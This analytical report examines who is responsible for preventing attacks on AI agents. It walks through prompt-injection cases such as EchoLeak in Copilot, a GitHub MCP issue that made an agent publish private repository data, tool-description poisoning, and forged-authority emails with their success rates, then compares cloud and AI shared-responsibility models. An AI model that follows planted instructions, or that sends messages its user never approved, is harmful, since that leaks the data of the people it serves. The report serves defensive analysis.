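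AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework in the measurements. Of the four organisations, only deepset offered to change anything. It promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

The researchers call the result a "structural accountability vacuum", though each answer is more reasonable on its own than that phrase suggests. A library that silently altered the text passing through it would cause problems for legitimate tools, and deployers do choose which servers to connect. But the answers fail in combination, because a deployer who vets a server at installation won't notice when its description changes a week later, and the application maker who is supposed to notice may be relying on a framework that doesn't check.

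For that attack, the framework makers look like the least-cost avoiders. The researchers propose that a framework store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user first connects the tool, and raise an alarm if the description changes. The check needs no AI and almost no computing time, and one framework could protect every application built on it. The check would not help against a description that was malicious from the start.

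None of the five reports went to a model vendor about its model. The study therefore can't show how a model vendor would have answered, even though the model made the largest difference in the measurements.

### Whether a model can ever resist every injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that model vendors can't solve prompt injection completely. If they are right, the other parties still have much to do. Their argument starts with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent can't tell from the email alone.

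The proof compares a situation where the approval is real with one where an attacker has invented it. The agent sees the same information in both, so under any policy it has the same probability of paying in each. Raising that probability lets more attacks through, and lowering it blocks more genuine requests. Better training can't remove this trade-off, because nothing in the text shows whether the approval is real.

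The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests because, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, it does not establish that such a pair of situations always exists. That depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records or ask the department head, it can tell the two situations apart. They forecast that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible.

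Their experiments are more worrying than the proof. They tested an email assistant whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise messages. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authority succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases when it had three separate runs, each with up to 15 rounds of revision. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails, written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

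The attacking model could read the assistant's instructions and got detailed feedback on every attempt, advantages that a stranger would often lack. Still, a patient attacker can buy a popular assistant and practise on it in private.

These results are compatible with the gains that Shaikh and Montaruli measured. A fixed set of known attacks tests how well a model resists someone who copies a published technique, while the revised emails test how well it resists someone who studies the model. The best models now stop nearly all of the known attacks. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not test Claude Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant models in the other study, so their figures don't show how those two would do against a persistent attacker.

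Training a model to resist injection can also backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign, a version given this extra training. When the user had authorised only reading and an email falsely claimed that a reply was permitted, the ordinary model replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%.

An easier step for a deployer is to add an instruction that outside messages need sign-off. In another test, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked for a permitted task and an outside message that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user's instructions said that outside messages needed sign-off, those rates fell to 0% and 12%, so the instruction helps a great deal but isn't reliable enough to use alone.

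Model vendors should keep improving their models, because each improvement reaches many deployments at once. But a deployer shouldn't give an agent access to 12,000 records just because the model's failure rate is low. It is safer to assume that some attack will eventually work, and that the login's permissions will determine how much data it takes.

### EchoLeak: one company could repair it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and work files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the instructions made it include internal information in its answer, in a form that the user's own program sent to the attacker. The user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and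 reported it privately to Microsoft.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft started work on the flaw in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May. The public advisory came on 11 June, with the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

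Microsoft could repair the flaw because it controlled nearly every step in the chain. It ran the assistant and its filters, made the programs that displayed the answers, and operated the service through which the data left. Aim Labs needed to persuade only Microsoft, which could protect every customer at once, but the fix still took about four months.

Microsoft also didn't have to make the model immune to attackers' instructions. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming content, which blocks one route for leaking data whatever the model does. They still recommend further defences because attackers can disguise instructions in other ways.

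EchoLeak also shows why it is risky to estimate a system's overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a rule about where images could load from. A single email got past all three because the people who wrote it had studied each safeguard and designed the email to defeat them together.

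### The GitHub connector: no single component was at fault

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's code repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, shows how a stranger could use the server to reach private material. The attacker opens an issue in the victim's public repository and puts instructions in it. When the victim asks their agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the instructions, collects information from the victim's private repositories and publishes it in the public one.

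The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. The agent published the names of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Every component did roughly what its maker designed it to do. GitHub's server returned an issue that anyone could read, and then private files that the user had permission to see. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The model followed a stranger's instructions, a weakness all models share to some degree. The user gave the agent access to every repository, which the connector allowed. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, recognised the lethal trifecta in this arrangement, and DevClass' headline for *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* included the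 phrase "no obvious fix".

Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and setting a rule that limits it to one repository per session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it had an interest in this answer, but the rule would have stopped the attack it demonstrated. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a reader's proposal for a more general version. Tools would carry labels for the trifecta's three elements, and once untrusted text had entered a run, the host would never allow all three in that run.

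GitHub did find things that it could do on its own:

- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking passwords and similar secrets. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, and a salary or a plan to move abroad is exactly that kind of data.
- In December, GitHub (2025) described a filter that removes hidden text before the model sees it. This does little against instructions that an attacker writes in plain view.
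- The same post introduced a lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the repository. That would block the stranger's issue. It would also keep the agent from reading bug reports from the public, which for many projects is the reason to connect it.

Invariant Labs was right that GitHub could not fix the whole problem. GitHub could offer a choice between safety and usefulness, but each user still has to make it.

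Lockdown mode later had a flaw of its own, which was clearly its maker's to fix. When several people shared one server, the mode saved the first user's identity and permissions and applied them to every later user, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*. It could then let through text that it should have blocked. The mistake was in one program with one maker, and correcting it required nothing from the model vendor or the user.

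### What MCP's July 2026 revision left to others

The maintainers of MCP could in principle protect every product that uses the standard, which is more than any other party could protect. Their largest revision so far, released on 28 July 2026, shows how much of that protection they chose to provide.

Some duties did move into the standard, which uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must not reuse login credentials from one authorisation service with another. The client must also check which service issued an authorisation code, if the service identifies itself. A server can no longer send the client a request at any time. It has to wait for a call and then ask for whatever it needs to complete that call.

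The page on tools, Model Context Protocol (2026), still only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it does not prescribe how a product involves its users. None of the listed changes requires a host to inspect tool descriptions or compare them with the versions the user approved, so application makers are still responsible for preventing the attack in the rejected report to the MCP software kit.

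The revision also removed sessions, which earlier versions used to keep track of a series of calls. Each session had an identifier that an attacker could steal. If a tool provider's server needs to remember something between calls, it must now issue a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back with its next call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers consider this an improvement, partly because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another.

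Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that this visibility could let an attacker who gets text in front of the model plant a handle or read one, and then use it like a password. The attack works only if the server doesn't check who is presenting the handle. A tool provider can prevent it by tying each handle to one user and making it impossible to guess. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, point out that the standard includes a warning to verify such data but leaves the method to developers.

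Zavodchik and colleagues work for Akamai, which sells protection for this kind of traffic. They go too far when they write that security boundaries are now entirely up to developers, because the new rules on credentials are real requirements. They are right about handles, and the tool provider will usually be responsible for fixing a mistake there.

Anyone who finds a flaw in an MCP product should also check which version of MCP it uses. The maintainers promise to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months, and products that haven't upgraded may still use the old sessions. A stolen session identifier can still be a problem in those products, and upgrading may fix it.

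## How cloud providers and their customers divide security duties

To settle in advance who must prevent which attack, cloud computing companies publish tables, known as shared-responsibility models, that assign some security duties to the provider and the rest to the customer. Several companies have since extended these tables to AI.

In cloud computing, a business rents computing power, storage or finished software over a network instead of running its own. The provider and the customer divide security duties roughly according to what each controls. A bank that rents servers from Amazon can't guard the building they are in, so Amazon does that. The bank decides which of its employees should see which files, since Amazon has no way to know.

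### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and the software that runs its services. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put there and how they configure it.

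The division of duties depends on the service. A customer of Amazon's EC2 rents a virtual server, a share of a physical machine that works like a separate computer. The customer must install security updates for the server's operating system, secure the programs on it and configure the firewall that Amazon supplies. A customer of S3, Amazon's storage service, decides who may open its files and chooses among the encryption options, but has no operating system to maintain.

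The provider and the customer share some duties, each for its own layer. For example, Amazon fixes flaws in its infrastructure, while the customer fixes flaws in its own operating systems and applications. If an incident report lists "missing updates" as the cause, it therefore has to name the outdated software so that readers can tell who was responsible for updating it.

### Three types of service

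The usual names for cloud services come from Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, which they wrote for the US standards agency. They separate the types by what the customer controls:

- With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents basic computing resources and controls the operating systems, storage and applications on them. EC2 is an example.
- With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer runs its own applications on a platform that the provider maintains. It controls the applications and perhaps some settings of the platform.
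- With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as web-based email, and controls at most a few settings.

Microsoft's table shows how duties shift between these types. The company's paper *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (Simorjay, 2017) explains an early version, and NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) divides duties similarly for cloud providers in general. The table below combines the two.

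| Duty | Infrastructure (IaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Identity: accounts and permissions | Customer | Shared: the provider runs the login system, the customer decides who gets in | Shared, in the same way |
| Application | Customer | Shared: the customer secures its own code, the provider the platform's software | Provider, apart from the customer's settings |
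| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Microsoft says customers always remain responsible for their data, their accounts, the management of access, and the devices people use to connect. Simorjay gives the example of a weak password, which can defeat the best security a provider offers. Physical security is the only duty he assigns wholly to the provider for every type of service.

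A service's category is only a rough guide to who has which security duties. Google Cloud lists its file storage service under infrastructure, where the customer has most of the duties. Amazon treats S3, which does much the same job, as a service whose operating system and platform Amazon runs. The NSA therefore tells customers to read the documentation and terms of each service they buy.

The NSA warns that customers often overestimate what cloud providers do to protect their data. Providers also don't have to detect attacks that exploit a customer's mistake, so a customer that sets a permission wrongly may get no warning from the provider.

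### The Capital One breach

On 22 and 23 March 2019, a former AWS engineer copied personal data that Capital One, an American bank, kept on servers it rented from Amazon. By Capital One's count, the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The largest group of records came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019 and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes.

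The thief also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, a year and a half after it discovered the breach, the bank found another 4,700 Social Security numbers in the stolen files. The US government believed it had recovered the data, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud.

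Capital One learned of the flaw on 17 July 2019, when an outside researcher reported it through the bank's disclosure programme. Two days later, the bank found that someone had already exploited it.

CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter in which Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's security chief, described the attack on Capital One. He wrote that the attacker got in through a firewall Capital One had misconfigured, and that the company had also set permissions that were probably broader than it intended. Schmidt believed the attacker then used server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server send a request the attacker couldn't send directly.

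SSRF was especially dangerous on Amazon's servers because of the instance metadata service. Programs on a rented server use this service to get temporary credentials, so that nobody has to store passwords in the code. The service answers only requests from the server itself, but SSRF lets an attacker make the server send the request. The attacker may then get the credentials, and with them every permission that the customer gave the server. The travel firm had a similar problem, since someone with a valid login could reach far more records than the login's task required.

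#### Who answered for it

Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million because it had failed to assess the risks properly before moving major operations to the cloud and had been slow to correct the weaknesses (OCC, 2020). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) also describes faults in the bank's network controls, its safeguards against data leaks and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors had missed numerous gaps, and the board had not acted effectively on some of the concerns they did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC has since released it from the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

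The fine fits the published division of duties, since customers are responsible for firewall rules and permissions on the servers they rent. But it doesn't clear Amazon, because the order concerns the conduct of a bank that the OCC supervises and contains no finding about the design of Amazon's service.

Customers and applicants sued both companies. The *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action* (2022) counts more than 60 lawsuits, which a judicial panel combined in one court. Mealey's (2020) reported that in September 2020 the judge allowed claims including negligence to proceed, in part or in full, against both Capital One and Amazon. The ruling meant only that the claims deserved a hearing, and the consumer case then ended in a settlement, which the law firm Moore & Van Allen puts at $190 million. The court therefore never decided how much of the blame was Amazon's. Still,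 Amazon's division of duties did not get it out of the case at the start, which is a reason not to treat a provider's table as final.

#### Who changed the product

Capital One says it fixed its configuration immediately, which protected Capital One. Only Amazon could change the metadata service for everyone else.

AWS released a second version of its instance metadata service in November 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how it works. A program must first ask for a secret token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, and then present the token each time it asks for credentials. By default, the network also discards the reply containing the token if it travels beyond the server. According to AWS's analysis, these steps block the vast majority of SSRF vulnerabilities.

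But the new version was optional. Both versions were on by default, and customers got the full benefit of the new one only after switching the old one off. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) and an AWS announcement (2024) describe the later steps below.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Amazon offers the safer version as an option |
| March 2023 | Amazon's new edition of the Linux operating system uses it by default |
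| November 2023 | Servers that customers create through the quick-start menu accept only the safer version |
| March 2024 | Customers can make it the default for all new servers in their account |
| Mid-2024 | Date Amazon set for making it the default on newly released server types |

The safer version took four years to become the default in the quick-start menu. A customer that changes its account-wide default must still update its existing servers separately, according to AWS's documentation.

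### The Snowflake thefts

In 2024, thieves took data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other businesses' data in the cloud. They needed only stolen passwords to log in because the accounts lacked a second login factor, such as a code from a phone.

As with Capital One, the harm reached beyond the account holders to the people whose details they had stored. Under the published division of duties, this failure lies with Snowflake's customers, because customers are responsible for accounts and access whatever type of service they buy. In Simorjay's example, Microsoft must make multi-factor authentication work, but the customer must set it up. A provider can therefore fully meet its duty while its customers' accounts stay open to anyone with a stolen password.

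Snowflake later tightened its defaults. Like the maker of the travel firm's assistant, Snowflake was probably the least-cost avoider, because changing one default could protect all its customers.

This case tests the division of duties more directly than Capital One's does, because the missing second login factor was a single setting. The customer was responsible for that setting, and the provider chose its default. The Capital One attack combined a bad firewall rule, broad permissions and a weakness in how Amazon handed out credentials, so people could argue about which mattered most.

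### The argument over unsafe defaults

Critics object that the model lets a provider ship a risky default and then blame the customer who leaves it in place. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden made this objection to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before Amazon released the safer metadata service. They argued that Amazon knew, or should have known, about the danger of SSRF. Google had included mandatory protection since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, according to their letter, quoted by CRN, and security experts had discussed Amazon's lack of it for five years. The senators concluded that "Amazon shares some responsibility" for the theft, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office.

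An Amazon spokesperson called the letter baseless. The company said the attacker had entered through Capital One's misconfigured firewall, and that SSRF was one of several methods that could then have reached the data. Schmidt added that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF, sold a firewall that could block it, and knew of no other noteworthy case among its customers.

Amazon also had a practical reason not to switch off the old version at once. Some customers' tools and scripts depended on it and would have broken. Customers' needs vary, and AWS presents their control over their own settings as a benefit of the model. A provider that locks down every default will get complaints from customers whose systems stop working.

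Amazon was right about the firewall and the permissions. Only Capital One could set the permissions, and narrower ones would have limited the theft whatever method the attacker used. Amazon's reply is much weaker on the metadata service. Other methods might have worked, but that does not justify leaving this one open, particularly when two competitors had already closed it. The need to support old scripts explains why Amazon kept the old version available, but it does not explain why new customers, who had no old scripts, still got it by default. Amazon described the old version as "fully secure" while recommending that customers turn it off.

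Amazon did agree to look for some customer mistakes, which is not the provider's duty under the division that the NSA describes. CIO Dive reported that Schmidt held Capital One responsible for the gaps but promised that AWS would start scanning the public internet for problems with customers' firewalls, which Amazon was in a good position to do.

Google has gone furthest in conceding the limits of shared responsibility, which it argues "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". It offers what it calls shared fate. Google says that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration and that customers can't keep up with the constant changes to cloud products, so the provider should supply a secure starting configuration and clear recommendations. It publishes ready-made setups, called blueprints, with its security recommendations already switched on. It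 also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz so that customers can use data about their security when seeking cyber insurance quotes.

Google's "shared fate" model offers less than its name suggests. Customers are still responsible for their data and access policies, the insurance comes from insurers, and Google does not commit to bearing a customer's loss. Google mostly offers better defaults and advice, which are useful but which a customer could reasonably expect under the older "shared responsibility" model too.

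"Misconfiguration", the term Google uses, covers both a customer that allowed access by mistake and one that never restricted access the provider had allowed by default. Simorjay mentions that Microsoft's web hosting service made new sites publicly visible by default and left it to the customer to restrict them. That default is sensible for a public website, but it exposes an internal tool if the customer overlooks the setting. The customer has then made a mistake, but the provider's choice of default determined the result. An investigator should therefore ask what the setting was when the customer first received the product, and whether the provider warned about it.

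### What makes the division workable

Despite these complaints, the two companies in the Capital One case could at least point to a written division of security duties and argue about one feature. Their ability to do this depended on four conditions.

Cloud security duties are usually divided between only two parties, so any duty that isn't the provider's must be the customer's, and an outsider who finds a flaw has at most two places to report it. The framework makers that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports could say that a third or fourth company was responsible. Cloud customers have a milder version of this problem when they combine several services. Google admits that the customer then has to work out how the controls interact, and that responsibilities during an incident "aren't easily defined" even between two parties.

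The provider and customer also have a contract that records who does what, and the NSA advises customers to ask the provider about any duty the service agreement leaves unclear. But the contract does little for people outside it. Capital One's applicants had not chosen Amazon or agreed to its division of duties, and they had to go to court to pursue Amazon.

Technology enforces much of the boundary. The provider keeps customers isolated from one another, and a customer who controls a virtual server still can't control the physical machine beneath it. When something goes wrong, investigators can often tell from the layer involved whether it was on the provider's side or the customer's. The customer has to trust the provider to some extent, because it usually can't test the underlying infrastructure and relies on outside auditors' assessments. The boundary is weakest in places like the metadata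 service, which Amazon built but which handed out credentials with permissions the customer had set. A fault on either side therefore made a fault on the other side worse.

Finally, the components behave predictably. The NSA describes cloud platforms as systems that "do what they're told", with no person at the provider checking the customer's instructions. This makes a wrong instruction dangerous, but it also makes it fair to hold the customer responsible for it. A firewall rule treats the same traffic the same way every time, and a permission either covers a file or doesn't. The travel firm can check which records a login reaches, but it can't check in the same way whether a model will follow instructions in the next email from a stranger. Even ordinary cloud services aren't perfectly predictable, since providers update them constantly and an update can weaken a setting that was safe when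 the customer chose it. The NSA recommends that customers have their own part of the cloud tested for weaknesses, within the provider's terms.

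## Responsibility models written for AI agents

The travel firm's assistant combined a product, a model, a connector and probably a framework, all from different companies. A cloud responsibility table with one provider and one customer therefore leaves out most of them. Microsoft, Amazon and three industry groups have published responsibility models for AI systems, and some of these divide duties among more than two parties.

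The travel-firm exploit is a good test of each scheme because someone must be responsible for the text the outsider planted, the login that gave access to 12,000 records, the data that left the firm and telling the customers. Tool poisoning adds the duty of checking the tool descriptions given to the model.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: platform, application and usage. The platform runs the model. The application is what the user works with, including any plugins and data connectors. Usage covers who may use the product and for what. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. Who that is depends on whether the customer buys a finished application, builds one on a rented model or runs its own model on rented machines.

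The travel firm bought a finished application, so its supplier is responsible for the platform and application layers. Microsoft wants a safety system in the platform to filter harmful input and output, and another in the application to inspect content entering the model's prompt and every exchange with a plugin or connector. By that standard, the assistant's maker should have had the application inspect the outsider's email before the model read it. The firm is responsible for usage, which includes identity and access, so the broad login is its mistake. According to Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust*, a customer of finished software must also secure any data it provides or generates.

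This works well when one company supplies everything, as Microsoft did with the Copilot product that EchoLeak affected. But the maker of the travel firm's assistant rents its model from another company, so anyone using Microsoft's scheme has to apply it twice, once between the firm and the assistant's maker and again between that maker and the model vendor. The connector's maker has no duties in either relationship, and its product is included only as something for others to inspect.

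### Amazon's cloud model and its agent matrix

CoSAI noted in its framework of 26 May 2026 that AWS had published no shared-responsibility model for AI. An Amazon employee was among the reviewers, so CoSAI probably did not overlook one. AWS still appears to have published none. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's document on its platform for running agents, repeats the general division between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

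Amazon does apply that division to prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security* covers Bedrock, a service through which businesses use models from several companies. Amazon secures the service, while responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". If the assistant's maker used Bedrock, it would be the customer, since the travel firm has no dealings with Amazon. The page mentions the company that trained the model only as a source of documentation. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon likewise handles incidents in the service itself, and customers handle their own.

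AWS defends its position by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, but language models cannot separate commands from other text as reliably as databases can. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites an article by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, "Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a badly written application runs them. Amazon supplies the database and expects customers to write safe applications. That is fair for databases, because a programmer can send the visitor's text separately from the command, and the database will then never run it. For prompt injection, AWS advises removing or escaping special characters, which would do little against an email that gives its instructions in ordinary sentences.

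Elsewhere AWS gives better advice. It recommends fixed controls outside the agent to limit which tools the agent can use and what data it can reach. An attacker can't get past these controls by manipulating the model. One example would be a login that gives the travel firm's assistant only limited access.

Amazon's main guide to agents is AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts them into four scopes. AWS uses a calendar assistant as its example:

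- In Scope 1, the assistant finds a free time and a person books the meeting.
- In Scope 2, it proposes a time and waits for approval before sending invitations.
- In Scope 3, someone asks it to arrange the meeting, and it sends the invitations without further approval.
- In Scope 4, it notices in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to hold another, and books it without anyone asking.

In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS separates agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how freely it acts without a person. AWS recommends permissions and boundaries to manage agency, and oversight to manage autonomy. Under the matrix, the travel firm's assistant is in Scope 3 if the employee tells it to answer the mail, and in Scope 4 if each new email starts it. AWS lists suitable controls for each scope under six headings, including identity, logging and limits on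 the agent's actions.

A firm that worked through the matrix would probably notice the broad login. AWS warns about the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. But the matrix doesn't divide the controls among the deployer, the model vendor and the tool provider. The AI Security Framework, which AWS (2026) published in May, also organises controls, but by use case, layer and phase.

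### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

The most detailed public scheme comes from CoSAI. It adds layers for information and for the model's maker to Microsoft's three, and extends the usage layer to cover business rules and regulation. CoSAI treats the layers as fixed because every AI system depends on them, while the parties in them vary from product to product. The scheme also describes eight roles.

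| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the travel-firm case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policy, legal compliance and everyday use | AI system governance; AI system users | The firm's managers; the employee |
| Information | Data and the rules for using it | Data provider | The firm, which holds the customer records |
| Application | The product, its tools and its safeguards | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | The assistant's maker; the framework maker |
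| Platform | The systems that run the model and the agent | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | Whoever hosts the model; the framework maker |
| Model provider | The model and its training | Model provider | The model vendor |

The scheme has no role for the connector's maker. "Data provider" comes closest, since it includes suppliers of the data a model uses while answering, but that role's duties concern the quality, origin and privacy of data. The connector's maker supplied a program, and the data belonged to the travel firm. For tool poisoning, CoSAI refers readers to a separate paper on MCP and tells them to check the scheme's assignments against the threats that paper describes.

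CoSAI gives framework makers "primary responsibility" for safety controls around the running of tools, and gives application developers a supporting responsibility. This contradicts what framework makers told Shaikh and Montaruli. However, a table in CoSAI's appendix makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, with the framework maker only in support. A framework maker who rejects a report and the finder who disputes the rejection could therefore both cite CoSAI.

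### One accountable party per component

CoSAI's central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. The term comes from a common management chart, in which the "accountable" party answers for the result and a "responsible" party does the work. These can be different organisations. The rule is meant to prevent a familiar argument in which the model vendor blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application team blames the model.

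In CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, the four accountable parties have these duties:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, for checking input and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
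- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, for defining what the chatbot could access and for having incident procedures.

The rule applies to each component, and an incident can involve many components, so one incident can have four accountable parties. But two of these duties overlap. The developer answers for controls on the chatbot's access to data, and the deploying organisation answers for deciding what the chatbot could access. In the travel-firm case, both duties cover the broad login, the most important weakness in the chain. The assistant's maker could say that the firm defined the access, and the firm could say that the maker failed to control it.

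A finer division solves this by giving each task one owner. The assistant's maker can be responsible for whether the product can run with its own login, the connector's maker for whether the connector supports limited access, and the travel firm for whether it set the limit. CoSAI recommends breaking systems into components this way, but it doesn't say how finely, and the components in its own example are too broad.

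Other parts of the document also depart from the rule. A table of the evidence that each layer should produce lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Another table, for customers who rent only infrastructure, labels every layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as meaning that the customer is fully accountable, and "provider-managed" as meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer. CoSAI presumably means that the provider manages the part of each layer that it supplies, but the labels don't show where that part ends.

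### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI shifts more accountability from the user's side to the companies that built the agent as the agent does more without a person. It adapted its six levels of autonomy from a standard for self-driving cars.

| Level | The person's part | CoSAI's example | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Does everything; the agent only informs | Search | User or organisation |
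| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approves the agent's plans | Drafting documents | Application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Watches it work | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

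The reasoning is sound at the lower levels. A person who starts each step can be expected to look at it. People who only approve plans depend on what the approval screen shows them, and the developer designed that screen. Users of the agent that IBM's researchers attacked approved text they could not see, which is a good argument for holding the developer accountable at L2.

The travel firm's assistant is at L3 if the employee watches it work, and at L4 if the employee steps in only when something looks wrong. At L4, unlike at L3, the agentic provider, here the framework maker, shares accountability with the assistant's maker. CoSAI asks the deploying organisation to classify each agent, so the travel firm would decide which level applied. The firm could therefore make the framework maker share accountability for the agent's behaviour by telling its staff to stop watching the assistant, even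 though the two companies have never dealt with each other.

CoSAI limits this problem by keeping the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries, escalation and the ability to intervene. Even so, the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't know how closely each deployer supervises it. It would be fairer to base the maker's share of responsibility on the autonomy the product allows by default, and the deployer's share on any supervision the deployer removes.

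The levels also determine how much testing CoSAI expects. At L2 and L3, an organisation should test every three months that people can override the agent. At L4 and L5, it should test the emergency stop every month or after each new deployment. CoSAI's example intervention plan allows about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. That could stop a long series of harmful actions, but it might be too slow in a case like the travel firm's, where the assistant needed to send only one email to cause harm.

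### Who answers for each kind of prompt

CoSAI also assigns responsibility for the different kinds of text that reach a model. Who is responsible depends on how much the customer has bought. "Customer" means the buyer of the service in that column.

| Kind of text | Rented infrastructure | Rented platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types or supplies | Customer | Customer | Customer |
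| The product's standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Documents the system retrieves | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Text for planning, calling tools and coordinating steps | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| The model's built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The travel firm bought a finished application, so only the table's last column applies. An outsider's email could fit two rows. The travel firm is responsible if the email counts as data the user supplied, and the assistant's maker is responsible if it counts as a document the assistant retrieved. Retrieval is the better description, because the employee neither wrote the email nor chose to show it to the model. But the table has no row for text from strangers, which is how indirect prompt injection arrives.

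Tool descriptions have no row either. The closest row covers the text for calling tools. In a finished product, the application developer is accountable for that text, which makes sense for tool descriptions too because MCP's host gathers them and passes them to the model. On a rented agent platform, the agentic provider is accountable.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on 22 June 2026. It makes one organisation, the Agent Owner, answerable for everything an agent does, and the owner cannot delegate its ultimate accountability. If the agent hands part of a task to another agent, a chain of accountability covers the handover.

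Agent 3SRM extends the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a set of 247 control objectives, which are results needed to keep a system secure. The matrix divides responsibility for them among five roles in the supply chain, namely the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider, the application provider and the AI customer. The alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general, but agents raise further problems because they act on their own, keep memories and use tools that belong to other organisations. Agent 3SRM therefore maps the matrix onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies duties that the matrix leaves open.

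The travel firm is the natural Agent Owner in the example, since it deployed the assistant and gave it a login. Treating the firm as the owner would help the 12,000 customers, who could complain to it without first finding out who made the connector. It would help less with repairs, because someone who finds an exploit would still have to go to other companies to get the model or the assistant's defaults changed.

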